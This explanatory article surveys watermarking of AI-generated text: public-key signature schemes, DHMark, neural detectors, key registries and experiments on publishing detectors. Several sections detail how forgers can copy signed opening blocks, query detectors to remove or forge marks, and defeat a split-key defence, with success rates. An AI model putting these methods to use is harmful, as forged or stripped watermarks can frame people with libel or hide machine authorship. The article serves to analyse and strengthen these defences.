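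Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than fifteen years. Still, Valsorda says the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography. A written record from 1997 could have prevented much of it.

Outsiders could clear the NSA of this suspicion because the seeds were public and anyone could repeat the calculation. An agency accused of forging a watermark could not clear itself this way, since a text forged with the key looks the same as a genuine one.

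A watermark key is also easier to rig than a curve. Valsorda estimates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first sixteen suitable curves from each, it would have had about 2³⁰, or a billion, options, too few to find the rare kind of weak curve that critics imagined. But an agency that issued watermark keys could rig one as a provider could, by trying about 100,000 of them at a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Deriving the keys from the clock in the same way would not rule this out, because the agency would need to wait only about 28 hours, on average, for a key that incriminated a particular dissident's essay.

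The provider and the agency could choose the key together so that neither could steer the result unless both cheated. Each would pick a secret random number and publish a cryptographic commitment to it before they exchanged the numbers and combined them into the key. The agency could still use the key to forge watermarks later.

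## Can everyone check while only the provider can mark?

With the watermarks now in use, anyone who can test a text for the mark can also write one that passes. Cryptographers have tried to build publicly verifiable watermarks, where the provider marks text with a secret key and anyone can test it with a published one. A court, a newspaper or an accused student could then run the test on their own computer without being able to forge the mark. The designs so far either stop working when someone edits the text or leave a way to forge the mark.

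### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits the document, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

A small example using RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the idea. Suppose a provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. It hashes a document and gets 4. To sign the document, it raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, a reader hashes the document and also gets 4. The reader then raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone has changed the document and its hash is now 5, the check fails.

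With numbers this small, a forger could split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits to prevent this.

Claude's images carry a signature of this kind in their metadata, but a text watermark has to hide it in the words.

### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues posted a way to do this in 2023. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, it was the first publicly detectable scheme that anyone had proposed. It works as follows:

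1. The model writes a short opening block in the normal way. In the experiments this was 16 or 32 characters.
2. The provider hashes the block and signs the hash with its secret key, which gives a signature of 328 bits.
3. The software can add spare bits for correcting errors. It then scrambles everything with a second hash of the opening block, so that the bits look random.
4. The model writes the next block. The software hashes it together with the blocks since the opening, and keeps it if the hash gives the next bit of the signature. If not, the model writes the block again.
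5. This continues until the text contains the whole signature. A longer text can then start again with a new opening block.

Each block has a 50% chance of giving the right bit, so the model needs about two tries per block. Hiding more bits in each block would shorten the marked passage, but every extra bit doubles the number of tries.

The detector tries each possible starting point as the opening block. It reads the bits from the blocks that follow, unscrambles them, corrects errors and checks the signature against the public key. If any signature is valid, the text is marked. In the experiments, the detector was given the starting point, and detection took about a hundredth of a second.

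An ordinary text has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. A university could check 10,000 unwatermarked essays without choosing a threshold and expect no wrong flags. But essays that the model had only proofread could still test positive.

The marked passage has to be about 1,000 tokens long with 16-character blocks and 2,000 with 32-character blocks, but the Code of Practice requires providers to mark anything over 200 tokens. Fairoze and colleagues kept their test model from ending its answer before the signature fit, which a chatbot could not do when writing a three-paragraph email.

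GPT-4 Turbo's grades showed no clear loss of quality from watermarking. But the average grades were only 27 to 40 out of 100 for every method, including unmarked text, and grades varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate loss.

### What the signature covers

Anyone can read the signature out of a marked text or use the same retry method to hide bits in their own text. But a forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an opening block that the provider has never signed. Fairoze and colleagues prove that anyone who could do so could also forge ordinary BLS signatures, the type they use.

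Their proof does not cover forged texts that share a stretch as long as the opening block with marked text the forger has seen. In the shortest version that stretch is 16 characters, the length of "In a statement, " with its final space. If a genuine marked passage opens with those words, a forger can copy them, read off the signature bits that follow, and have another model write a libel whose blocks give the same bits. The public detector accepts the libel because the signature matches the copied opening.

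Fairoze and colleagues note that a provider can adjust this length. Signing a longer opening would force the forger to copy more, but the forger could still write anything after it. A signature over the whole text would prevent this, but it would fail if anyone changed a single word.

### What editing and predictable words do

Even with the short opening block, light editing destroys the mark. Each block's hash depends on the earlier blocks in the passage, so changing one letter scrambles about half of the bits after it. The error correction in the experiments could repair only two errors. Because the software works on characters, a word processor that turned straight quotation marks into curly ones could break the signature.

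If an editor changes each token with a probability of 1%, the chance that a 1,000-token passage remains unchanged is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. By comparison, OpenAI's statistical watermark survived in 66% of 400-token passages after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words.

A marked text can contain several signatures, and one intact signature is enough for detection. But a quoted passage may start in the middle of one signature and stop in the middle of the next, so the scheme guarantees detection only if about 2,000 tokens in a row survive.

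Another problem is that predictable text may not be able to carry the required bit. In an example that Fairoze and colleagues borrow, the model has just written that the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus. The next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if its block gives the wrong bit, trying again will not help. After a fixed number of tries, their software accepts the wrong bit and relies on error correction to repair it. Allowing for two such errors lengthens the hidden data from 328 to 360 bits.

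This works for news articles with an occasional fixed phrase. Suppose each block carries one bit, and one block in a hundred has only one possible wording, which gives the wrong bit half the time. The signature would then survive in about 73% of passages. If three blocks in a hundred are fixed, it would survive in about 9%. A stronger error-correcting code would help, but it would need more bits and so a longer text. Computer code and legal boilerplate would be especially hard to sign.

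### Accepting an edited text

Suppose a model writes, "The minister did not take the money," and someone deletes "not". If the detector still finds the mark, the accusation appears to come from the provider's model. If it doesn't, anyone can remove the mark by changing one word.

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, turned this conflict into a proof. They measure how far apart two texts are by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For a given number of edits d, they define two properties:

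- Robustness: the detector accepts every text within d edits of a genuine marked text.
- Soundness: nobody can make the detector accept a text that is d or more edits away from every genuine marked text.

A detector that outputs only yes or no can't satisfy both definitions, because a text exactly d edits from a genuine one would have to pass under the first and fail under the second.

The proof depends on using the same d twice, so the theorem would not apply to a scheme that guarantees accepting texts with up to five edits and rejecting those with fifty or more. But that scheme would still accept the sentence without "not", because it is one edit from the original. The argument doesn't depend on who holds the key, so the same choice arises for watermarks with a secret key.

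Fan and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a detector that gives two answers. Their software hides a fixed pattern throughout most of the text and uses the last few hundred tokens to hold a signature covering all of that text. If the detector finds both marks, it reports that the text is genuine and unchanged. If it finds only the pattern, which survives light editing, it reports that the model wrote the text and someone altered it.

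But the pattern comes from a published constant and an ordinary hash function, so anyone can write text that contains it. A forger could write a libelous text with the pattern but no signature, and the detector would report it as the provider's text with some edits. Only a report that the text is unchanged is hard to forge, and a single edit to the provider's text prevents that report. The provider could use a secret-key watermark for the pattern, but then the public could not run that part of the test.

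Another approach is to sign what the content means instead of its exact form. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. A neural network reduces the picture to an embedding, a list of numbers that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The provider signs the embedding, then hides it and the signature in the picture with a robust watermark. To check a picture, the verifier extracts both, tests the signature with the public key, computes a new embedding from the picture and compares it with the extracted one.

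In a study of images, Fairoze and colleagues prove that this scheme works if the embedding is reliable, but show that present embeddings are not. An attacker can adjust a different picture until its embedding matches the signed one. Better models resisted this somewhat more, so future ones may be good enough. The scheme also guarantees only that the watermark survives ordinary handling, not deliberate removal.

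For text, the embedding would have to stay the same when someone paraphrases a sentence but change when someone deletes "not". The hidden data would also be longer, and a signature alone takes about 1,000 tokens.

### DHMark's signed records

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DHMARK*, keep the signature out of the text. The provider signs a short record and publishes it in a registry, and the text contains only statistical evidence that points to the record. The scheme works as follows:

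1. The provider picks a random 32-bit number for the text and signs it together with a hash of the context, which includes the prompt, the model and its settings. It publishes the signed record.
2. The software turns the number into 96 one-bit targets. Each target adds up three of the 32 bits and is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.
3. For each likely next token, the software computes a label from the token, the four tokens before it, the context and a secret key. The label consists of one of the 96 targets and a vote, 0 or 1.
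4. The model chooses among the tokens whose votes are correct. If there are none, it chooses normally, which happened at about 27% of positions.
5. The verifier collects the votes in a finished text, takes the majority for each target and compares the results with the signed record.

An edit removes or changes a few votes, and the majority usually still comes out right.

The labels rely on a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. The software converts each token and its surroundings into a number and raises it to a secret power, as the provider does in VOW. The provider publishes a standard number raised to the same power. Without the secret, nobody should be able to compute the labels or tell them from random ones.

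However, the verifier also has to know the labels. Fu and colleagues suggest several cryptographic tools that might let outsiders check a label, but they have not built one, and their prototype uses a placeholder for this step. Any tool that worked would also help forgers, because someone who can check any token's vote can try candidate words one at a time, keep those with the correct vote, and so write new text that matches an existing record.

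Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim. A positive result means that the text contains evidence consistent with a record the provider signed. It does not show that the provider's model wrote the whole text, and a document can pass because someone pasted a marked passage into it. The signature prevents a forger from creating a new record, but not from writing text to match an existing one.

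Fu and colleagues tested the prototype on 30 prompts, using the open model Llama 3 8B to generate 2,000-token answers. The detector accepted all the unedited answers. After each of eight kinds of alteration, such as replacing a tenth of the tokens or cutting out a quarter of the text, it accepted 29 or 30 of the 30. It accepted 80% of 500-token answers with a tenth of the tokens missing. The researchers have not yet tested paraphrasing or measured how the mark affects writing quality.

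The detector also rejected all 90 controls, which were unmarked texts, marked texts checked against the wrong context, or both. Ninety tests are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%. Under the paper's method, unmarked text should agree with about half of the targets in any record, so roughly half of the unmarked texts should have passed at a 50% threshold, but none passed even at 30%. The prototype may measure agreement on a different scale from the paper's formula.

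Checking a text also requires the right context. A teacher who finds a suspicious essay does not know what prompt the student typed, and in the experiments marked text always failed the test when checked against the wrong context.

### Detectors that are neural networks

UPV, a 2024 system by Aiwei Liu and others, uses one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark. The provider publishes only the detecting network, on the theory that nobody can reconstruct the marking network from it. Milis and colleagues accept that such a watermark is unforgeable even with a public detector.

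Fairoze and colleagues are more sceptical and point out that schemes of this kind have no formal guarantee against false results or forgery. A forger with a copy of the detecting network can run it as often as they like and keep any rewording that raises the score, without learning how the marking network works. The attacks on image embeddings succeeded in a similar way. Signatures have a much better record after decades of attempts by cryptographers to forge them.

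### Who vouches for the public key

With a signature-based watermark, only the provider holds the signing key, but anyone can check a text with the public key. The provider therefore can't lie about a test, refuse to run one or see the texts that people check. It could still make secret exemptions, and someone could still steal its key.

The private key would be easier to protect than the keys in use now. Fairoze's scheme uses it about once every 1,000 tokens instead of at every token, so a provider could keep it inside a hardware security module and have the servers that run the model send requests to it. Changing the key every month would not reduce accuracy. Twenty providers with five years of monthly keys would have 1,200 public keys, and checking a text against all of them would add practically no false positives. If a provider closed down, its public keys would still work.

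Someone still has to run a registry that tells readers which public key belongs to which company. Whoever runs it could list a forger's key under Anthropic's name, and the forger's text would then test as Claude's. They could also delete a company's genuine key, and that company's marked text would then test negative. The intruder who broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority, exploited the same weakness by issuing certificates that tied Google's name to the wrong key.

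Certificate Transparency is a better remedy here than it is for secret detection keys, because the registry contains no secrets. Anyone could keep a copy and report any changed entry. Each provider could also publish its keys on its own website and watch the registry for false ones.

DHMark's registry would have more power, because it holds a record for each marked text as well as the providers' keys. If the operator lost a record, the text would no longer test positive. The records could also compromise privacy, because each one includes a hash of the context. Someone who guessed a user's exact prompt and settings could hash the guess and look for a match.

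### If the mathematics fails

A provider can safely publish the detection key only while nobody can compute the secret key from it. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

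The best public clue is an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued three days earlier. It told organisations to check their systems for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves, old Diffie-Hellman groups and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. That would include P-256, though the problem would be in the mathematics, not the seed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified larger curves and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

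The BLS signatures in Fairoze's scheme are pairing-based, so they fall in a category the agency named. DHMark does not specify which group of numbers it would use. It could use a larger curve, but Fu and colleagues suggest pairings as one of the tools for the step they have not built. VOW also depends on a secret power, and its safety depends on the group in the same way.

If Valsorda is right, anyone able to run the attack could compute a provider's signing key from its public key and forge its mark. Valsorda suspects that the attack is still expensive, so few organisations could run it. The secret-key watermarks in use today have no public key to attack, and the pseudorandom functions behind them are not in any of the categories on the list.

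Changing to another signature scheme would make the text longer. The table assumes the rate in the experiments, 328 bits per 1,000 tokens.

| Signature | Length in bits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| BLS, as in the experiments | 328 | about 1,000 |
| ECDSA with the larger curve P-384 | 768 | about 2,300 |
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | 3,072 | about 9,400 |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, in its smallest version | 19,360 | about 59,000 |

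Valsorda regards P-384 and RSA as stopgaps and wants everyone to move to the post-quantum standards. A text would have to be as long as a short novel to hold one signature made with ML-DSA, one of those standards.

Researchers are working on shorter post-quantum signatures, but these need years of testing. One candidate, HAWK, has signatures less than a quarter as long as ML-DSA's, though hiding one would still take about 13,500 tokens. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK.

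## What would it cost to publish a detector for the watermarks in use?

Signatures hidden in text are still too fragile for ordinary chatbot answers, so for now a public text detector would have to work with secret-key watermarks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not offer such a detector. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

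Researchers usually say that a public detector would help people remove and forge the watermark. Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, pointed out that nobody had measured how much it would help, and ran the experiments in October 2026.

### What attackers gain from a detector

The researchers had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write watermarked answers, averaging 360 tokens, to 1,000 questions. Some attackers tried to make these answers test negative. Others took human-written answers of about 220 tokens and tried to make them test positive. The detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000.

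The table shows how often attackers succeeded against two watermarks that each used a single key. The attackers had no detector, a detector that gave a yes-or-no result, or one that scored every token. They either reworded the whole text with another model or changed about one word in ten.

| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes or no | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rewording | Gumbel-max | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
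| | Green list | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Removal by changing words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| | Green list | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| Forgery by rewording | Gumbel-max | 0% | 0.6% | 21% |
| | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |
| Forgery by changing words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |
| | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

A yes-or-no detector barely helps a forger, because it doesn't show which words to change. It is slightly more useful to someone removing a watermark. They can try a mild rewording, then a stronger one, and keep the first that tests negative, so the text stays closer to the original.

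An attacker who can see a detector's score for every token can almost always remove the watermark by rewording the text, and forgery becomes practical. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector. A public detector should not return p-values either, because an attacker can work out token scores from them.

A published detector would help attackers remove watermarks, but that harm looks smaller given what they can already do. The attackers in the table reworded text with a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote it. When the researchers used an unrelated open model on a watermark with two keys, rewording succeeded about 99% of the time without any detector. A detector most helps people who want to keep nearly all of their wording, such as a student with a polished essay.

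### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues then looked for a way to let anyone run a detector without giving away the whole key. They used TextSeal, the watermark that Sander and colleagues designed at Meta, which already switches between two keys at random to vary the model's answers. The split-key defence publishes one of the keys:

1. For each new token, the software picks the public or the private key at random, with equal chances, and uses Gumbel-max with that key to choose the token.
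2. Anyone can score a text with the public key. About half of the tokens in a marked text followed that key, which is enough to detect the mark if the text is long.
3. The provider scores the text with both keys and averages the totals. This average decides whether the text carries the watermark.
4. The provider also subtracts the private total from the public one. In a genuine text each key chose about half of the tokens, so the totals should be close. An attacker who relied on the public detector will have moved the public total much further than the private one.
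5. If the text tests positive and the public total is far too high, the provider reports a forgery. If it tests negative and the public total is far too low, the provider reports that someone removed the watermark.

To decide what counts as "far", the software swaps the public and private scores of randomly chosen tokens and recalculates the difference, repeating this 50,000 times. In a genuine text the two keys are interchangeable, so the real difference should be similar to those produced by the swaps. If fewer than one in 1,000 swaps produce a difference as large as the real one, the provider treats the text as tampered with. The check takes about a quarter of a second.

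An unmarked 200-token text scores about 200 with each key, as with plain Gumbel-max, with a standard deviation of about 14. The standard deviation is 10 for the average of the two scores and 20 for their difference. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 puts each threshold about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. The provider therefore reports a watermark when the average is above 231, and tampering when the difference is more than 62 in the relevant direction. The public detector reports a watermark when its score is above 244.

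| Text | Public total | Private total | Average | Difference | Provider's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | No watermark |
| Genuine marked text | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | Watermark |
| Crude forgery | 290 | 200 | 245 | 90 | Forged |
| Removal with the public key | 140 | 220 | 180 | −80 | Watermark removed |
| Rewording without a detector | 210 | 212 | 211 | −2 | No watermark |

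The crude forger started with human text and swapped in words that the public key favours. Those words are random with respect to the private key, so the private total stayed at about 200. In the last row, rewording damaged both halves of the watermark equally, and the provider cannot tell the result from human writing.

The defence caught most attackers who did not know about it. Forgers who changed one word in five fooled the public detector 99% of the time but passed both of the provider's tests only 19% of the time. Those who changed two words in five almost always fooled the public detector but never passed both tests.

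The same approach worked with two-key versions of the green list and of SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. However, a provider would have to start generating text with the two-key version, and the published key would not detect text generated before the switch.

### Attackers who know about the private key

A forger who knows the defence can aim for a public score high enough to raise the average above its threshold, but not so high that the imbalance reveals the forgery. Milis and colleagues tested this with attackers who had full access to the public scores. The most successful attack, which changed words, fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and passed both of the provider's tests 45% of the time.

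The worked example shows why a careful forger can do so well. Suppose the forger brings the public total to 262. If the private total is 200, the average is 231 and the difference is 62, so both tests are at their thresholds. If the private total is 210, the average is 236 and the difference is 52, and the forgery passes. If it is 190, the average is 226, and the provider reports no watermark. The forger can't see the private total, but by chance it is above 200 in about half of human texts.

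A provider could demand stronger evidence before accepting that its model wrote a disputed text. If it required an average that unmarked text reaches only once in 100,000 tries, the forger's chance in this example would fall from about 50% to about 20%. But the provider would then recognise only about 77% of genuine 200-token texts like the one in the table, down from 97%.

Knowing the defence helped people who tried to remove the watermark by rewording the whole text. They got past both tests 99% of the time, compared with 81% for people who reworded without a detector, though people without one could reach 93% by rewording slightly more heavily. Among people who only changed words, the best-informed attackers succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 26% for uninformed ones, and altered the text about half as much.

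Milis and colleagues conclude from these results that the provider's liability is real but limited, and that watermark detection could therefore be public. That seems right for removal, because paraphrasing already removes watermarks so well. But a 45% success rate is a weak limit on forgery. A forger who wrote three versions of a libel, each with an independent 45% chance of passing, would have an 83% chance that at least one passed.

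The bound also depends on attackers having no access to the private test. The researchers suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners such as social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism checkers. But if a plagiarism checker showed its results to students, a forger could enrol on a course and submit versions until one passed. Even a yes-or-no answer would be enough, because the forger could already have used the public scores to get most of the way to a passing text.

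In a further experiment, attackers forged the watermark without the detector by collecting many watermarked answers and estimating the pattern from them. This changes both totals, so the imbalance test can't detect the forgery. The forgery worked on most texts when the watermark's choices depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when they depended on the previous three. Using the watermark creates this risk whether or not the provider publishes a key.

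The experiments used small open models, and the defence was less consistent outside English. A multilingual test used about 70 texts for most languages. In that test, attackers who used the public scores to change one word in five got past both removal tests 1% of the time in English and 64% of the time in Hindi, where the watermark was weaker to begin with.

### What the public half can settle

Suppose someone forges a chatbot statement and it spreads on social media the day before an election. Journalists test it with the public key and find the watermark. The provider runs its private test and announces that the statement is a forgery. The journalists cannot repeat that test, so they again have to trust a provider that has a stake in the result, and its answer may come too late. A court could ask for a cryptographic proof of the private result, like those PVMark produces, but nobody has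 built one for the imbalance test.

The public key gives better protection against a provider that falsely claims to have found its watermark. If a company made such a claim about an official's old dissertation, anyone could test the dissertation with the public key. A genuine mark would have both halves, so if the text were long and the public half were missing, that would be strong evidence against the company's claim. This assumes the company published the key before it saw the dissertation.

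Outsiders could also use the public key to check that a provider marks the products it says it marks. They could test private documents on their own computers without sharing them. A social media platform could build several providers' public keys into one tool, which would help meet the Code of Practice's requirement that detectors work together.

But the public test works poorly on short texts. Suppose a watermark raises the average score by a for each key and token. Over T tokens, the public total is then a√T standard deviations above chance, while the average of both totals is a√(2T) above it. The public detector therefore needs about twice as much text to be as certain as the provider. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Milis and colleagues measured these detection rates:

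| Text | Public key | Both keys |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers from Qwen2.5-7B, about 360 tokens | 91% | 98% |
| First 100 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 58% |
| First 100 tokens from Gemma-3-4B, a model with more predictable wording | 1.6% | 6.4% |

By this reasoning, the public key would detect only about 58% of 200-token texts from Qwen, and the Code requires a watermark in texts longer than that.

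A provider that now uses a single key would also lose some of its own accuracy, because half of its marked tokens would look random to each key. If OpenAI could split its watermark in the same way, a rough calculation suggests that its detection rate for 200-token passages, at the same 1% false positive rate, would fall from 80% to about 47% with both keys. The public, with one key, would detect about 23%. Missed watermarks are already one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping its text detector closed.

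The imbalance test also creates a new kind of false accusation, that someone removed a watermark from text that never had one. Human text can fail either this test or the watermark test, so the total rate of wrong flags roughly doubles. If a university ran 10,000 unmarked essays through both tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it should expect about ten reports of a watermark and about ten reports of a removed one. A student in the second group would have to answer a charge of using AI and hiding it, based on a key the student cannot examine. The university could avoid this by ignoring the removal reports or using a much stricter threshold for them.

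Publishing a key is also permanent. A provider can choose a new public key for next month's text, but anyone can keep using the old one to write text that appears to be from the earlier month. Once half of the secret is public, a thief needs only the other half to forge the whole watermark.

### Running a yes-or-no service

A provider could keep both keys on its own server and let the public submit texts. Users would lose the independence and privacy that a published key offers, since they would have to show the provider their documents and trust its answer. In return, the provider could use the whole watermark, hide the scores and limit how often people submit texts. It could also replace the service's key if it were stolen, without asking anyone to update their software.

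Limiting requests would hinder forgery more than removal. A forger who can't see scores can keep rewording a text until one version tests positive by chance. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or 100 days at ten a day. At 1 in 100,000, it would take about 27 years. Removing a watermark takes far fewer attempts. In the experiments with a yes-or-no detector, the rewording attackers sent at most five versions of each text, and any useful public service would have to allow that many requests.

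Changing words one at a time takes one detector request per change, or perhaps thirty for a 360-token answer. A daily limit would slow this down but wouldn't stop someone with several accounts. If the provider required proof of identity to prevent multiple accounts, it would learn who was checking which document.

Milis and colleagues also suggest that the detector could answer at random when a score is close to the threshold, making it harder to find the point where the watermark disappears. They have not tested this. The detector would have to give the same random answer each time it received the same text, or an attacker could submit the text repeatedly and take the majority answer. Honest users with borderline texts would get a meaningless answer unless the service had a third reply for uncertain cases, and that reply would reveal to attackers that they were near the threshold.

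Logs could help the provider notice dozens of requests for nearly identical texts, but the Code's deletion rule prevents it from keeping the texts for comparison. A short fingerprint of each text could link similar versions, though the Code does not specify whether a provider may keep fingerprints.

People without technical knowledge may also misread a public detector's results, as Milis and colleagues accept. They expect the detector to be most useful for text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as an email from someone's AI agent. The recipient could check whether a machine wrote it instead of guessing from the style.

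### The checkers for pictures and sound

Providers already run public detection services for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced an image checker in May, and the company added audio and an interface for developers in July. For an image, the tool looks for signed metadata and an invisible SynthID watermark. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. A public text service could treat negative results the same way.

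The image watermark is closer to the text case than the metadata is, because OpenAI lets the public query a detector without publishing what the detector needs to run. The company therefore already accepts that people might use the detector to check whether they have removed an image's watermark. It treats text differently because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited", a phrase that Rijo quotes.

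Public access has not guaranteed good results for images either. In August, the news site Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public checkers from thirteen large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and ran 243 tests. Seven providers did not appear to have a dedicated tool. Of the tools they found, only one recognised all the images made with its own company's AI.
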